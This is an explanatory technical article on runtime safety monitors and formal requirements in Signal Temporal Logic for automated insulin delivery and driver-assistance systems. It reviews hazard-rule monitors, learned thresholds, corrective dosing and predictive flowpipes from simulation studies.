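# Runtime Safety Monitors and Adaptive Control in Insulin Delivery and Semi-Autonomous Driving

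## Insulin delivery and driver assistance as control loops that include a person

Automated insulin delivery and driver assistance are both forms of feedback control. Software reads a sensor, adjusts an insulin pump or a car's throttle, brakes and steering, and then reads the sensor again. In both, a person shares the work: someone with diabetes eats, exercises and takes extra doses of insulin, and a driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether a stated safety requirement holds or is about to fail. A predictive monitor also checks forecasts of future states, which gives the controller a chance to change its action before harm occurs. The benefit depends a good deal on how accurately the person's behavior can be forecast.

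*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025, applies one method to both insulin delivery and driver assistance. A neural network predicts a range of future glucose levels or accelerations. A monitor compares that range with a requirement written in Signal Temporal Logic (a formal language for statements about quantities over time), and hand-written rules then adjust the insulin, or the throttle and brake. Only the predictor is learned, and all the experiments run in simulation.

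### Type 1 diabetes and the insulin loop

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make it, so the person must take insulin for life. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, blood glucose below 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and a severe episode can end in seizures, loss of consciousness or death. Too little causes hyperglycemia, glucose above 180 mg/dL, and years of it can lead to blindness, amputations and cardiovascular disease, according to the review *Integrating Multiple Inputs Into an Artificial Pancreas System*. The agreed clinical target is at least 70 percent of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with much stricter allowances for time below that range. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that the risk is asymmetric, and that designers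 usually prioritize avoiding low glucose over tightly controlling high glucose.

The loop starts with a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that transmits readings to a phone, a receiver or the pump's controller. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so its readings lag behind blood glucose, a delay that matters most after meals and during exercise. The pump delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin, both as a steady background supply (basal insulin) and as larger single doses (boluses) for meals or to correct high readings. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the control algorithm as the link between the two devices, interpreting current and predicted glucose and adjusting insulin delivery.

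Regulators approved the first automated system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. It recalculated basal insulin every five minutes from current and predicted readings, according to the trial report *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*. The trade publication Close Concerns reports in *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* that the American Diabetes Association now calls automated delivery the preferred system for everyone with type 1 diabetes.

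Most commercial systems are still hybrids. The software adjusts basal insulin, and some products add correction boluses, but the user has to announce each meal by entering its carbohydrates so that the system can calculate a bolus. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) likewise describes control algorithms that work alongside doses the patient gives manually. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026), a review of 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals, notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget to enter them. Such algorithms can infer a meal from the glucose curve, but typically only 25 to 40 minutes after the meal begins. Even without meal announcements, the loop would not be self-sufficient. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review of open-source devices, gives the example of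 a sensor change while glucose is rising, which leaves the controller with no data.

A late start matters because insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues put its onset at roughly 10 to 15 minutes and its peak at one to two hours, and *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* adds that some of its effect may last up to eight hours. The review *Closed-loop therapy* therefore still recommends announcing meals and taking the bolus before eating.

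Nor can the pump take insulin back. The Bergman minimal model, a standard simplified description of glucose and insulin that Singh and colleagues use, makes the point in three equations:

dI/dt = −n(I + I_b) + u/V

dX/dt = −P₂X + P₃I

dG/dt = −S_G·G − X(G + G_b) + D

Here I is plasma insulin measured from its basal level I_b, X is the delayed action of insulin on glucose, and G is glucose measured from its basal level G_b. The pump rate is u, V is the volume in which the insulin spreads, and D is glucose arriving from a meal. The remaining symbols are rate constants that differ between patients. The pump rate cannot be negative, so once u reaches zero, insulin falls only as fast as the body clears it. With the population averages that Singh and colleagues list, plasma insulin halves in about seven and a half minutes, while X takes about 28 minutes to halve even after plasma insulin has returned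 to its basal level. Real delays are longer because the model omits the absorption of insulin from under the skin.

An insulin-only pump can lower glucose by delivering insulin, or it can stop delivery, but it cannot raise glucose. A rise depends on the body's own metabolism or on the person eating something.

### Driver assistance and the duty to supervise

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does all the sustained driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. Two functions matter most at the lower levels. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, which it tracks by radar, camera or both. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Either function alone is Level 1. Level 2 automation controls both steering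 and speed at the same time, and the driver must supervise at all times.

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision looks imminent, usually because the driver has not braked or has braked too gently. Since it intervenes briefly and does not take on any sustained driving, it does not raise a car's level on the SAE scale.

At Level 2, the driver must keep watching the road, judge whether the car is responding properly, and take over at once if it is not, even if the car gives no warning. Although some systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, drivers still have the same duty to supervise and must notice when the car steers wrongly.

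### The same loop at two speeds

Insulin delivery and driver assistance have the same parts, but the person has a different role in each. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) treats the patient as the "plant", the engineering term for the thing being controlled. The patient also disturbs the loop by eating and can act as a second controller by taking a manual dose. In driving, the plant is the car, the driver is a second controller, and most of the disturbance comes from other road users.

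| Part of the loop | Insulin delivery | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Continuous glucose monitor | Cameras, radar, speed and acceleration sensors |
| Predictor | Forecasts glucose from past readings, insulin and meals | Forecasts motion from speed, pedal positions and the gap ahead |
| Controller | Sets basal rate and bolus | Sets throttle, brake and steering |
| Actuator | Insulin pump | Powertrain, brakes and steering gear |
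| Body or car | The patient's metabolism | The vehicle |
| Person | Eats, exercises, announces meals, adds doses | Supervises, overrides, takes over |
| Time step in Dong and colleagues | 3 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Forecast in Dong and colleagues | 30 minutes ahead, from the past 30 minutes | 2 seconds ahead, from the past 3 seconds |

A step in the insulin loop lasts 1,800 times as long as a step in the driving loop, which affects how useful a warning is. Someone who learns that their glucose will probably be low in half an hour has time to eat, and the food may raise it in time. A driver with two seconds' notice has to see the warning, understand it and move a foot, which may take most of those two seconds, so there is a stronger case for letting the car's software act on its own.

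Mistakes last longer in the slower insulin loop. A driving controller that brakes too hard can release the brake within a few steps, unless something hits the car first, but an oversized bolus at lunch may still be lowering glucose in the afternoon.

Dong and colleagues run their insulin experiments in the UVA/PADOVA simulator, a set of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for preclinical experiments. For driving they use CARLA, a road and traffic simulator, with software agents representing cautious and aggressive drivers. In their driving scenario, one car follows another on a straight road and the controller sets only throttle and brake, so it is closer to adaptive cruise control than to a complete Level 2 system.

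### Why checking the controller is not enough

A controller can meet every requirement on its own output and still be part of an unsafe system. Bagheri and colleagues collect requirements for insulin controllers, including one to stop dosing once the pump has delivered a maximum amount, which an engineer can check from the controller's commands. Another is that glucose always stays above 70 and below 180. The commands alone are not enough to verify this, because glucose also depends on the patient.

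If s is the present state, a is the controller's action and h is what the person does next, then the next state is some function f(s, a, h). Suppose a patient announces a large meal and the controller gives the matching bolus, but a phone call keeps the patient from eating. The dose was correct for the information the controller had, but glucose may still fall dangerously low. Similarly, a car can stay within its steering limits while the driver, who should have taken over at a faded lane marking, is looking elsewhere. Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that a safety argument for insulin delivery has to cover the pump, the sensor, the patient's physiology and the patient's behavior together.

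Verification at design time can attempt this by including a model of the person in the proof. In *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017) do so for a PID controller, which computes its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. They represent meals as random disturbances and search for the three gains that minimize the probability of glucose reaching an unsafe level, using a solver that can rigorously bound this probability. They also ask how large a disturbance a given controller can withstand before that probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

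Singh and colleagues prove the stronger result that glucose stays within its limits at all times for every patient whose parameters lie in assumed ranges. The proof depends on six inequalities. One requires the insulin action available at the upper glucose limit to exceed the largest meal disturbance the designer has allowed for, so the theorem does not cover a patient who eats more than that. Another concerns the lower limit, where the controller has already cut its demand for insulin to zero and the body must overcome the remaining insulin action. These guarantees are useful, but only as reliable as the bounds on eating and physiology they assume.

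Learned components make design-time verification harder. Bagheri and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated patients to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. Its typical error on test data was 3.03 mg/dL, well below their threshold of 12. They then used a formal verifier to check whether its predictions were consistent with basic physiology, for example that a large enough meal leads to a predicted glucose above a set value. The network initially violated every property they checked. Some properties held after they narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. A larger network passed some checks that the small one failed, but failed others that the small one passed. They reported that 99.75 percent of the samples were in the normal glucose range, so the low average error was weak evidence of accuracy at the high and low glucose levels that a safety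 case must address.

A runtime monitor checks safety for the current patient, using the data received so far, rather than for every possible patient and meal. If an unannounced meal starts to show in the sensor readings, the monitor can adjust its forecast without a preset limit on the meal's size. But it can't detect the meal before the sensor does, its forecast may be wrong, and even a correct warning helps little if the pump has already stopped. In *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Feng (2025) distinguishes predictive monitoring, which anticipates unsafe behavior, from shielding, which blocks unsafe actions. A shield sits between a policy and the actuator or user, and some shields penalize or replace a bad action instead of just blocking it.

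### What "learned" and "adaptive" mean

Engineers use machine learning in three places in these loops, and a fault has different effects in each. Learned perception turns raw signals into a description of the situation, such as the position of a car in a camera image. A learned predictor forecasts how that situation will develop. A learned policy chooses the dose or the pedal position. If perception misses a stopped truck, the predictor and the monitor both treat the road as empty, so even a perfect check of the forecast will find nothing wrong. An error in the predictor gives the controller a bad number, but an engineer can still read the rule that acts on it. A learned policy may have no readable rule. Insulin systems need less perception than cars because the sensor supplies glucose as a number, but inferring an unannounced meal from the glucose curve is a similar task.

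Strictly, a learned controller is one that chooses its actions wholly or partly with a model fitted to data. Bagheri and colleagues use "learning-enabled controller" more loosely, for a learned predictor combined with a separate dosing algorithm. They apply the term to Tandem's Control-IQ, a commercial insulin system in which linear regression forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and a conventional control algorithm adjusts the dose. Dong and colleagues also use hand-written controllers that take input from a learned predictor. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a pilot crossover trial in which a neural network served as the controller itself. It kept patients' glucose in range 86.1 percent of the time, against 87.5 percent for an established predictive algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation.

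"Adaptive" is also ambiguous. In classical control theory, an adaptive controller re-estimates its own parameters as it runs. For example, an insulin controller might revise its estimate of a patient's insulin sensitivity, which changes during the day, and adjust later doses accordingly. Dong and colleagues call a controller adaptive when it changes its action according to the monitor's result. Their dosing rules stay fixed, so the same patient, meal plan, glucose reading and monitoring result always produce the same dose. Adaptive cruise control is called adaptive because it adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and it may not be adaptive in either of the other senses.

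## Writing safety requirements as formulas a machine can check

A monitor can check a requirement only after someone has written it unambiguously. "Keep the patient's glucose safe" leaves open which readings count as safe, over what period, and whether a short dip matters. To write the same requirement in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), an engineer has to choose a measured quantity, a threshold and a time period.

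### The parts of a formula

The smallest STL formula is an atomic condition, an inequality that is true or false at a given moment. BG > 70 is an example, where BG is blood glucose in mg/dL. The quantity can also be something computed from the measurements, such as the rate at which glucose is changing. Engineers join conditions with the usual logical connectives (and, or, not, implies) and add time with three operators, each of which has a window [a, b] counted from the present moment:

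- **Always**, G[a,b] φ: the condition φ holds at every moment in the window.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] φ: φ holds at one moment in the window or more.
- **Until**, φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ becomes true at some moment in the window, and φ holds up to that moment.

With time in minutes, "glucose stays above 70 for the next three hours" becomes G[0,180] (BG > 70). The operators can be nested. G[0,1440] (BG < 80 ⇒ F[0,30] (BG ≥ 80)) requires that whenever glucose falls below 80 over the next day, it returns to at least 80 within 30 minutes. If u is the pump rate, (u = 0) U[0,60] (BG > 80) requires the pump to stay off until glucose is above 80, which must happen within an hour.

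### How far a trace is from failing

A true-or-false check that BG always stays above 70 gives the same result whether the lowest reading is 71 or 110. The robustness degree replaces that result with a margin. For BG > 70 the margin is BG − 70, and for BG < 180 it is 180 − BG. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

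Here is a short glucose trace with its margins for BG > 70:

| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 96 | 88 | 79 | 74 | 76 | 83 |
| Margin above 70 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

The smallest margin is 4, so the trace satisfies G[0,25] (BG > 70) with a robustness degree of +4. If the reading at minute 15 had been 66, the degree would have been −4.

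For "until", each moment at which ψ might become true gets a score equal to the smaller of ψ's margin at that moment and φ's worst margin up to then. The robustness degree is the highest score. For example, (BG > 70) U[0,15] (BG > 80), evaluated at minute 10, requires glucose to climb back over 80 without first dropping to 70. The margins above 80 are −1, −6, −4 and 3, so only the last moment can satisfy the formula. The worst margin above 70 up to then is 4, and the smaller of 3 and 4 gives a robustness degree of 3.

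A degree of +4 means no sensor error smaller than 4 mg/dL would change the verdict, which is helpful when the sensor is imperfect. But the degree of an "always" formula reflects only the worst moment, so five minutes at 66 and three hours at 66 both score −4, although the second is much more dangerous. Formulas that mix quantities also need a common scale, because the smaller of "4 mg/dL" and "0.3 units of insulin" means little without one.

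The trace above was also complete before anyone evaluated it, whereas a monitor running on a patient does not have the next three hours of readings. It can detect a violation of G[0,180] (BG > 70) as soon as glucose reaches 70, but by then the warning is late. Dong and colleagues instead forecast glucose and compute a robustness interval over the range of predicted values. An older approach identifies in advance the combinations of situation and command that tend to lead to harm, and the monitor checks for them.

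### From hazard analysis to rules

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) developed that approach for insulin delivery. A later paper by the same group, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended it to driving. Both papers build on STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a control problem. According to STAMP, whether a command is safe depends on the state of the whole system when the controller issues it.

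The analysis begins with the accidents that the designers want to prevent, and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them:

| System | Hazard | Accident it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery | H1: too much insulin | Complications of hypoglycemia |
| Insulin delivery | H2: too little insulin | Complications of hyperglycemia |
| Driving | H3: the car breaks the safe distance to the vehicle ahead | Forward collision |
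| Driving | H4: the car brakes to a complete stop with no vehicle ahead | Collision with the vehicle behind, or congestion |

The analyst then divides the possible states of the system into three regions. The controller tries to keep the system in the safe region, which Zhou and colleagues set at 120 to 150 mg/dL for glucose and a gap of two to four seconds for the car. The hazardous region contains the states that can lead to accidents. The states in between are possibly hazardous. From any of them, at least one available command would return the system to safety, but without it the system drifts into the hazardous region. The hybrid study uses a deliberately small safe region and a large hazardous region to avoid missing unsafe commands.

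A context is a set of ranges for a few informative quantities. For insulin these are glucose, its rate of change, the insulin on board (insulin already delivered that has yet to act) and its rate of change. The controller has four possible commands: increase, decrease, stop or keep the current insulin rate. The analyst lists every pairing of a context with a command and keeps the pairings that could move the system into a hazard. Zhou and colleagues call these unsafe control actions, and each becomes a formula of the same shape:

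G[t₀,tₑ] (context and command ⇒ F[0,T] hazard)

The formula means that, at any point during operation, if the controller issues this command in this context, the hazard follows within time T. T is how long the command can keep affecting the system, which for insulin is hours. People with domain knowledge have to choose the accidents and quantities by hand, but software can list the pairings and use simulation to find the dangerous ones. This process produces twelve rules for insulin and six for driving.

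The 2021 paper instead writes its rules as "in this context, do not issue this command". Such a rule becomes false as soon as the controller issues the command in that context, so the monitor can detect the violation immediately. The later version is more informative because it includes the resulting hazard, but it can't be confirmed until the hazard occurs or T has passed. While the system runs, the monitor therefore checks only the left-hand side and treats a match as a prediction of the hazard on the right.

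### One insulin rule and one driving rule

The last insulin rule covers a controller that carries on as before while glucose is already falling:

(BG < target) and (BG falling) and (insulin on board steady or rising) and (insulin on board > β) and (command = keep) ⇒ F[0,T] H1

Suppose the target is 120, glucose is 105 and falling, and the patient has 2.4 units of insulin on board, still rising. If this patient's threshold β is 1.8 units, all the rule's conditions on the context hold. Keeping the present insulin rate then triggers the rule, because the insulin already in the body will keep lowering glucose for some time. Stopping the pump would not trigger it, and neither would keeping the rate with only 1 unit on board at the same glucose reading. A monitor that compared glucose with a fixed limit of 70 would give no warning in either situation.

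In the driving rules, headway time is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, and relative speed is the car's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead. The first rule is:

(headway time < β) and (relative speed > 0) and (relative speed rising) and (command ≠ decelerate) ⇒ F[0,T] H3

Suppose a car is traveling at 25 meters per second, 45 meters behind another that is traveling at 20 meters per second and slowing down. The headway time is 45/25 = 1.8 seconds, which is below the thresholds of two to three seconds that Zhou and colleagues learned, so the situation matches the rule's context. The gap is closing at 5 meters per second. At that rate the cars would collide in nine seconds, and they would collide sooner if the lead car kept slowing down. The monitor raises an alarm if the controller does anything other than slow the following car.

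Any deceleration, however gentle, satisfies the rule. The formulas use categories of command, such as "decelerate" and "stop insulin", and contain no amounts apart from the thresholds. This simplicity makes the rules easy for a clinician or engineer to read and check, but it makes it harder for the monitor to choose a correction.

### Learning the thresholds from injected faults

Experts can say that a lot of insulin on board is dangerous when glucose is falling, but not exactly how much is dangerous for a particular person. Zhou and colleagues leave these thresholds blank in the rules and fill them in from data, using fault injection. Their software runs the controller with a simulated patient or car and temporarily corrupts one of its variables, for example by freezing a reading, forcing a command to zero or its maximum, or adding an error. They injected 882 faults for each patient and,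 in the hybrid study, 1,200 for each driving scenario.

The next step is to label the runs in which a hazard occurred. For insulin, Zhou and colleagues use an established risk function that is zero at a glucose of about 112.5 and rises on both sides:

risk(BG) = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381])²

The formula averages low-glucose and high-glucose scores separately over a window of about an hour. It marks the window as hazardous if the low-glucose average is above 5 or the high-glucose average is above 9, and that average is still rising. A steady hour at 77 mg/dL scores about 5 on the low side, and one at 187 mg/dL scores about 9 on the high side. The monitor therefore learns to predict a hazard with slightly different thresholds from the familiar limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL.

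The thresholds come from an optimization over the hazardous runs. For a condition of the form "quantity ≥ β", let r be the measured quantity minus β, which is just its robustness degree. If r is negative, the rule misses a run that did end in a hazard. If r is large, the threshold is so loose that the rule will also match many harmless situations. An ordinary squared error is smallest at r = 0 and penalizes small errors on both sides equally, so it tolerates thresholds that miss some hazards. Zhou and colleagues instead minimize the average of

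e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

The first term grows very quickly when r is negative, and the second grows steadily when r is positive. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at about r = 0.5, just on the side where the rule still catches the hazard. In the hybrid study's preliminary test on 50 runs, this method converged in 0.02 seconds, compared with 21.79 seconds for an earlier method, TeLEx, and produced a more accurate monitor.

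In the 2021 paper's tests on three virtual patients, thresholds fitted to the individual patient missed at most 2 percent of hazards, while thresholds learned from a wider population missed between 21 and 28 percent. In the hybrid study, thresholds learned from faulty runs missed 2 percent of hazards, while those learned from fault-free runs missed 27 percent. Nobody can inject dangerous faults into a real patient's pump to collect training data, so the faulty runs have to come from a simulated copy of the patient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to transfer patient-specific models from simulation to reality.

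### A wrapper around the controller

The finished monitor is a wrapper that reads the controller's incoming sensor data and outgoing commands, and needs no access to its code. The same rules can therefore be used with different controllers that do the same job. The monitor has to derive any values it can't read directly. For insulin delivery, it estimates insulin on board from past pump commands, using a curve that peaks about 75 minutes after delivery, and infers "increase" or "decrease" from the slope of recent doses. In the car, it computes headway and relative speed from radar and speed readings.

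Zhou and colleagues recommend placing the monitor as close to the actuator as possible, for example inside the pump, so that a fault or an attacker has little chance to alter a command after the check. Checking the rules takes about 16 microseconds for insulin and 3 for driving, compared with 18 milliseconds for a recurrent neural network. The design assumes that the sensor data are correct, since the controller and the monitor would both act on a false reading.

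### What the monitors achieved

The 2021 experiments used 20 virtual patients, ten in the Glucosym simulator and ten in UVA/PADOVA. The two simulators used different dosing controllers. Each run simulated about twelve hours after dinner in five-minute steps, with no exercise or further meals. Without a monitor, 33.9 percent of the faults injected in Glucosym led to a hazard, with a range of 6.7 to 92.4 percent across patients. Hazards took about three hours to develop on average. The hybrid study repeated the insulin experiments and added four simulated driving scenarios with a vehicle ahead, using OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software used in real cars. In the driving scenarios, the average time from fault to hazard was 6.4 seconds.

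Zhou and colleagues compared their monitor with several others. One applied general medical guidelines, including "always between 70 and 180". Another used a physical model to forecast the effect of the next command. Two were neural networks trained to classify commands as safe or unsafe. The researchers also tested their own rules without learned thresholds. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hazards caught. A perfect score is 1.

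| Monitor | 2021, Glucosym | 2021, UVA/PADOVA | Hybrid, Glucosym | Hybrid, UVA/PADOVA | Hybrid, OpenPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.75 | not applicable |
| Physical model | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent network | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Rules, thresholds not learned | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
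| Rules, thresholds learned | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The hybrid paper's abstract reports an increase in F1 of "up to 4.7 times" over the baselines. This comes from the OpenPilot column, where the score rises from 0.17 to 0.97. The weak baseline there raises an alarm when the car is about to brake hard for at least a second, so a fault that keeps the car accelerating does not trigger it. It missed 90 percent of the hazards. The recurrent network scored slightly higher than the rules in the same experiment. The guideline monitor, which scored 0.41 in 2021, was also a weak baseline. Its false-positive rate on that simulator was 0.99, compared with 0.07 for a similar monitor in the hybrid study. The stronger evidence for the rules is that they did well in all five columns and that learning the thresholds improved them every time.

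These scores count individual time steps, but a patient is more likely to count nights disturbed by false alarms. In 2021, the tuned monitor gave at least one false alarm in about 10 percent of the simulated nights without a hazard. A decision tree, another baseline, did so in 56 percent of such nights on one simulator and nearly 100 percent on the other.

Zhou and colleagues also let the monitors intervene. If a monitor predicted too much insulin, it stopped the pump, and if it predicted too little, it delivered a fixed maximum dose. With the tuned rules, this prevented 54 percent of hazards and caused eight new ones. The decision tree gave the longest warnings, but prevented only 40.3 percent and caused 227 new hazards, because many of its interventions were unnecessary. The physical model prevented 4.3 percent, mostly because it warned too late. Early warning helps only if it is reliable.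 Even then, an insulin pump cannot raise glucose, which Zhou and colleagues give as one reason the success rate was not higher.

The hybrid study also used the rules to train neural networks, penalizing a network whenever its output disagreed with them. This improved the feed-forward network for insulin (from 0.71 to 0.82 on UVA/PADOVA) but made both networks worse for driving, where the rules without learned thresholds were poor. The study also trained a network to estimate the time left before a hazard. Its average error was 0.12 seconds for driving and 45 minutes for insulin, where the monitor's warnings came about 100 minutes before the hazard. Differences in physiology and in the faults seem the more likely causes of the insulin error. The paper suggests that patients' unpredictable behavior may be partly responsible, but the simulated patients did not eat or exercise during the runs.

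Finally, Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on records from 168 people aged 14 to 71 who had used Tandem's Control-IQ system for six months in a clinical trial. The F1 score was 0.86, about a tenth lower than in simulation. The monitor predicted 99.5 percent of the serious events, such as 15 minutes or more below 54 mg/dL, but this figure doesn't account for false alarms. Because the test replayed recorded data, no patient received a warning and no dose changed. The test shows that the rules can detect danger in real glucose traces with real meals, but not whether acting on the warnings would have helped.

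### From a warning to a corrective dose

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023; accepted for publication in June 2025) addresses how to respond to a predicted hazard in insulin delivery. It adds a table of corrective actions, also written in STL, using the operator "since", which works like "until" but looks backward in time. Each rule requires the controller to take a suitable action within a set time of the system entering a given context. If glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is low and falling, the action is to increase insulin. If glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is high and rising, the pump must stop. In some contexts two actions are acceptable, such as decreasing insulin or stopping it.

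KnowSafe turns these categories into actual doses in three stages:

1. Two neural networks forecast the patient's state, one for the next 30 minutes and one for the next two hours. If any forecast value falls outside 70 to 180 mg/dL, the time left until then becomes the deadline for a correction.
2. A planning algorithm borrowed from robotics searches for a path back to the target range. It grows a tree of randomly sampled states and discards any step that is physiologically unrealistic, such as glucose falling more than 5 or rising more than 3 mg/dL in five minutes. The path must also avoid the hazardous region and fit within the deadline.
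3. Another network converts the path into a sequence of insulin doses. During training it incurs a penalty whenever a dose contradicts the table of corrective actions.

Zhou and colleagues reran 6,545 simulations in which a fault had caused a hazard, and KnowSafe kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in 92.8 percent of them. In the rest, glucose went above 180 far more often than below 70, and it never fell below 54. A system using only the rules succeeded in 50.9 percent of the simulations. It used the same rules for the direction of each correction but had no good way to choose the amount. A system with KnowSafe's network design but no expert rules succeeded in 52.7 percent.

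Two other systems came closer. One used KnowSafe's forecasts but replaced the path planner with a single network, and it reached 88.5 percent. Most of the improvement over the weaker systems therefore seems to come from good forecasting, with the planner adding about four points. A method adapted from unmanned vehicles reached 85.4 percent, but it intervened in 96.9 percent of 11,095 simulations that had no hazard and caused new hazards in 21.3 percent of them. KnowSafe intervened unnecessarily in 5.4 percent and caused no new hazards.

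As in the earlier studies, the simulated patients did not eat or exercise. Zhou and colleagues tested the forecasts on real patient data, with a typical error of 6 to 8 mg/dL. Recorded data cannot show how glucose would respond to a new dose, so they tested the corrections only in simulation. Each network is trained for one patient and needs retraining if that person's physiology or equipment changes.

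### When the formula itself is wrong

All of these methods check behavior against a formula, and even a perfect check gives no protection if the formula is wrong. The ten requirements for insulin controllers that Bagheri and colleagues collect illustrate several ways a formula can be wrong.

One of the requirements, as printed, has the controller deliver more insulin while glucose is below the target. "Below" is presumably a slip for "above", since more insulin would push low glucose even lower. The printed requirement translates easily into STL, and a monitor would enforce it as written. A consistency check might reveal the mistake, because another requirement suspends dosing when glucose falls below a threshold, and no controller can do both at once. An error that contradicts no other requirement would be harder to find.

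Other requirements are reasonable in most cases and wrong in some. One limits how long glucose may stay below its 10th percentile. If the percentile comes from the patient's own history, it might be 150 for someone whose glucose usually runs very high, and the rule would limit how long that patient could stay at a healthy 140. The requirement that glucose always stay between 70 and 180 is stricter than the clinical target, which allows up to 30 percent of readings outside that range, so a patient who meets the target may violate the requirement every day. "Interrupt in a safe way if trustworthy control is not guaranteed" is sensible, but it can't be written as a formula until someone defines "safe way" and "trustworthy" in terms of measurements.

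A formula can also fail to capture the requirement it is meant to express. Bagheri and colleagues give separate requirements for their glucose predictor that insulin takes time to act, and that its concentration in the blood peaks after a certain time. They write both as the same formula: after a large enough dose, the first five predicted glucose values lie outside the normal range and the sixth lies inside it. If a patient takes insulin before a meal with their glucose at 150, even an accurate forecast would violate this formula. Choosing thresholds by trial and error can also make a formula a poor test of the requirement. Their small network passed a check that a meal of a given size, eaten at a glucose of exactly 180, leads to a prediction above 200. It failed when they raised the threshold to 210, and also when they kept it at 200 but allowed the starting glucose to be anywhere from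 180 to 183. The pass is therefore little evidence that the network has learned how meals affect glucose.

Zhou and colleagues derive their rules more systematically, but the rules can only refer to quantities that the analyst chose. One driving rule treats deceleration as unsafe when the vehicle ahead is distant and pulling away, since stopping for no reason could cause a collision from behind. The rule has no variable for pedestrians, so it would also flag a car that brakes for someone stepping into the road. An insulin rule treats reducing insulin as unsafe when glucose is high and rising with little insulin on board, but a patient about to go running might do this because exercise lowers glucose. The simulations included no pedestrians or exercise, so neither case arose.

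A missing rule causes the opposite error. When no context on the list matches, every formula of the form "context and command ⇒ hazard" is true by default, and the monitor raises no alarm whatever the controller does. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a simulated attacker who knows all the rules and interferes only when none of them applies. With the learned thresholds, the attacks caused no hazards, but when the researchers lowered the headway thresholds to less than about a second, some attacks caused hazards that the monitor never detected. They note that an attacker who found a dangerous context missing from the list could also cause undetected hazards, and an ordinary fault could occur in such a context by accident.

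## Checking a range of predicted futures against a requirement

Most forecasting networks predict one future for each input, which is a problem when the future depends on what a person does next. Suppose a patient has taken insulin for dinner. If they eat on time, their glucose in half an hour will be about 130 mg/dL, but if they eat late, it will be about 60. A network trained to minimize mean squared error on equal numbers of both cases would forecast 95. That is well above the hypoglycemia threshold of 70, so a monitor checking the forecast would raise no alarm, even though half of these evenings end in hypoglycemia. Forecasts of a car's acceleration have the same problem when the driver may or may not brake.

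Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, found similar uncertainty in city data. Air-quality records that matched for five hours varied widely over the next five. Small errors could also change whether a record met a requirement. When they raised a traffic limit from 50 to 51, the number of ten-hour records that always stayed below it rose from 1,241 to 1,359.

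### Flowpipes

Their alternative, which Dong and colleagues adopt, is a flowpipe, a forecast that gives an interval of values for each future time step. The network makes repeated, slightly randomized forecasts, and software fits a bell curve to the values for each step. A confidence level then determines the interval's width. For a curve with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, the 95 percent interval runs from 70.4 to 109.6.

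A trace belongs to the flowpipe if it lies inside the interval at every step. The flowpipe therefore contains infinitely many traces, including some no patient could produce, such as one that jumps from the bottom of the interval to the top in three minutes. The bell curve is also a rough fit when there are two distinct possibilities. For the two dinners above, it would give an interval of about 26 to 164, which covers both outcomes but also many values that neither dinner would lead to.

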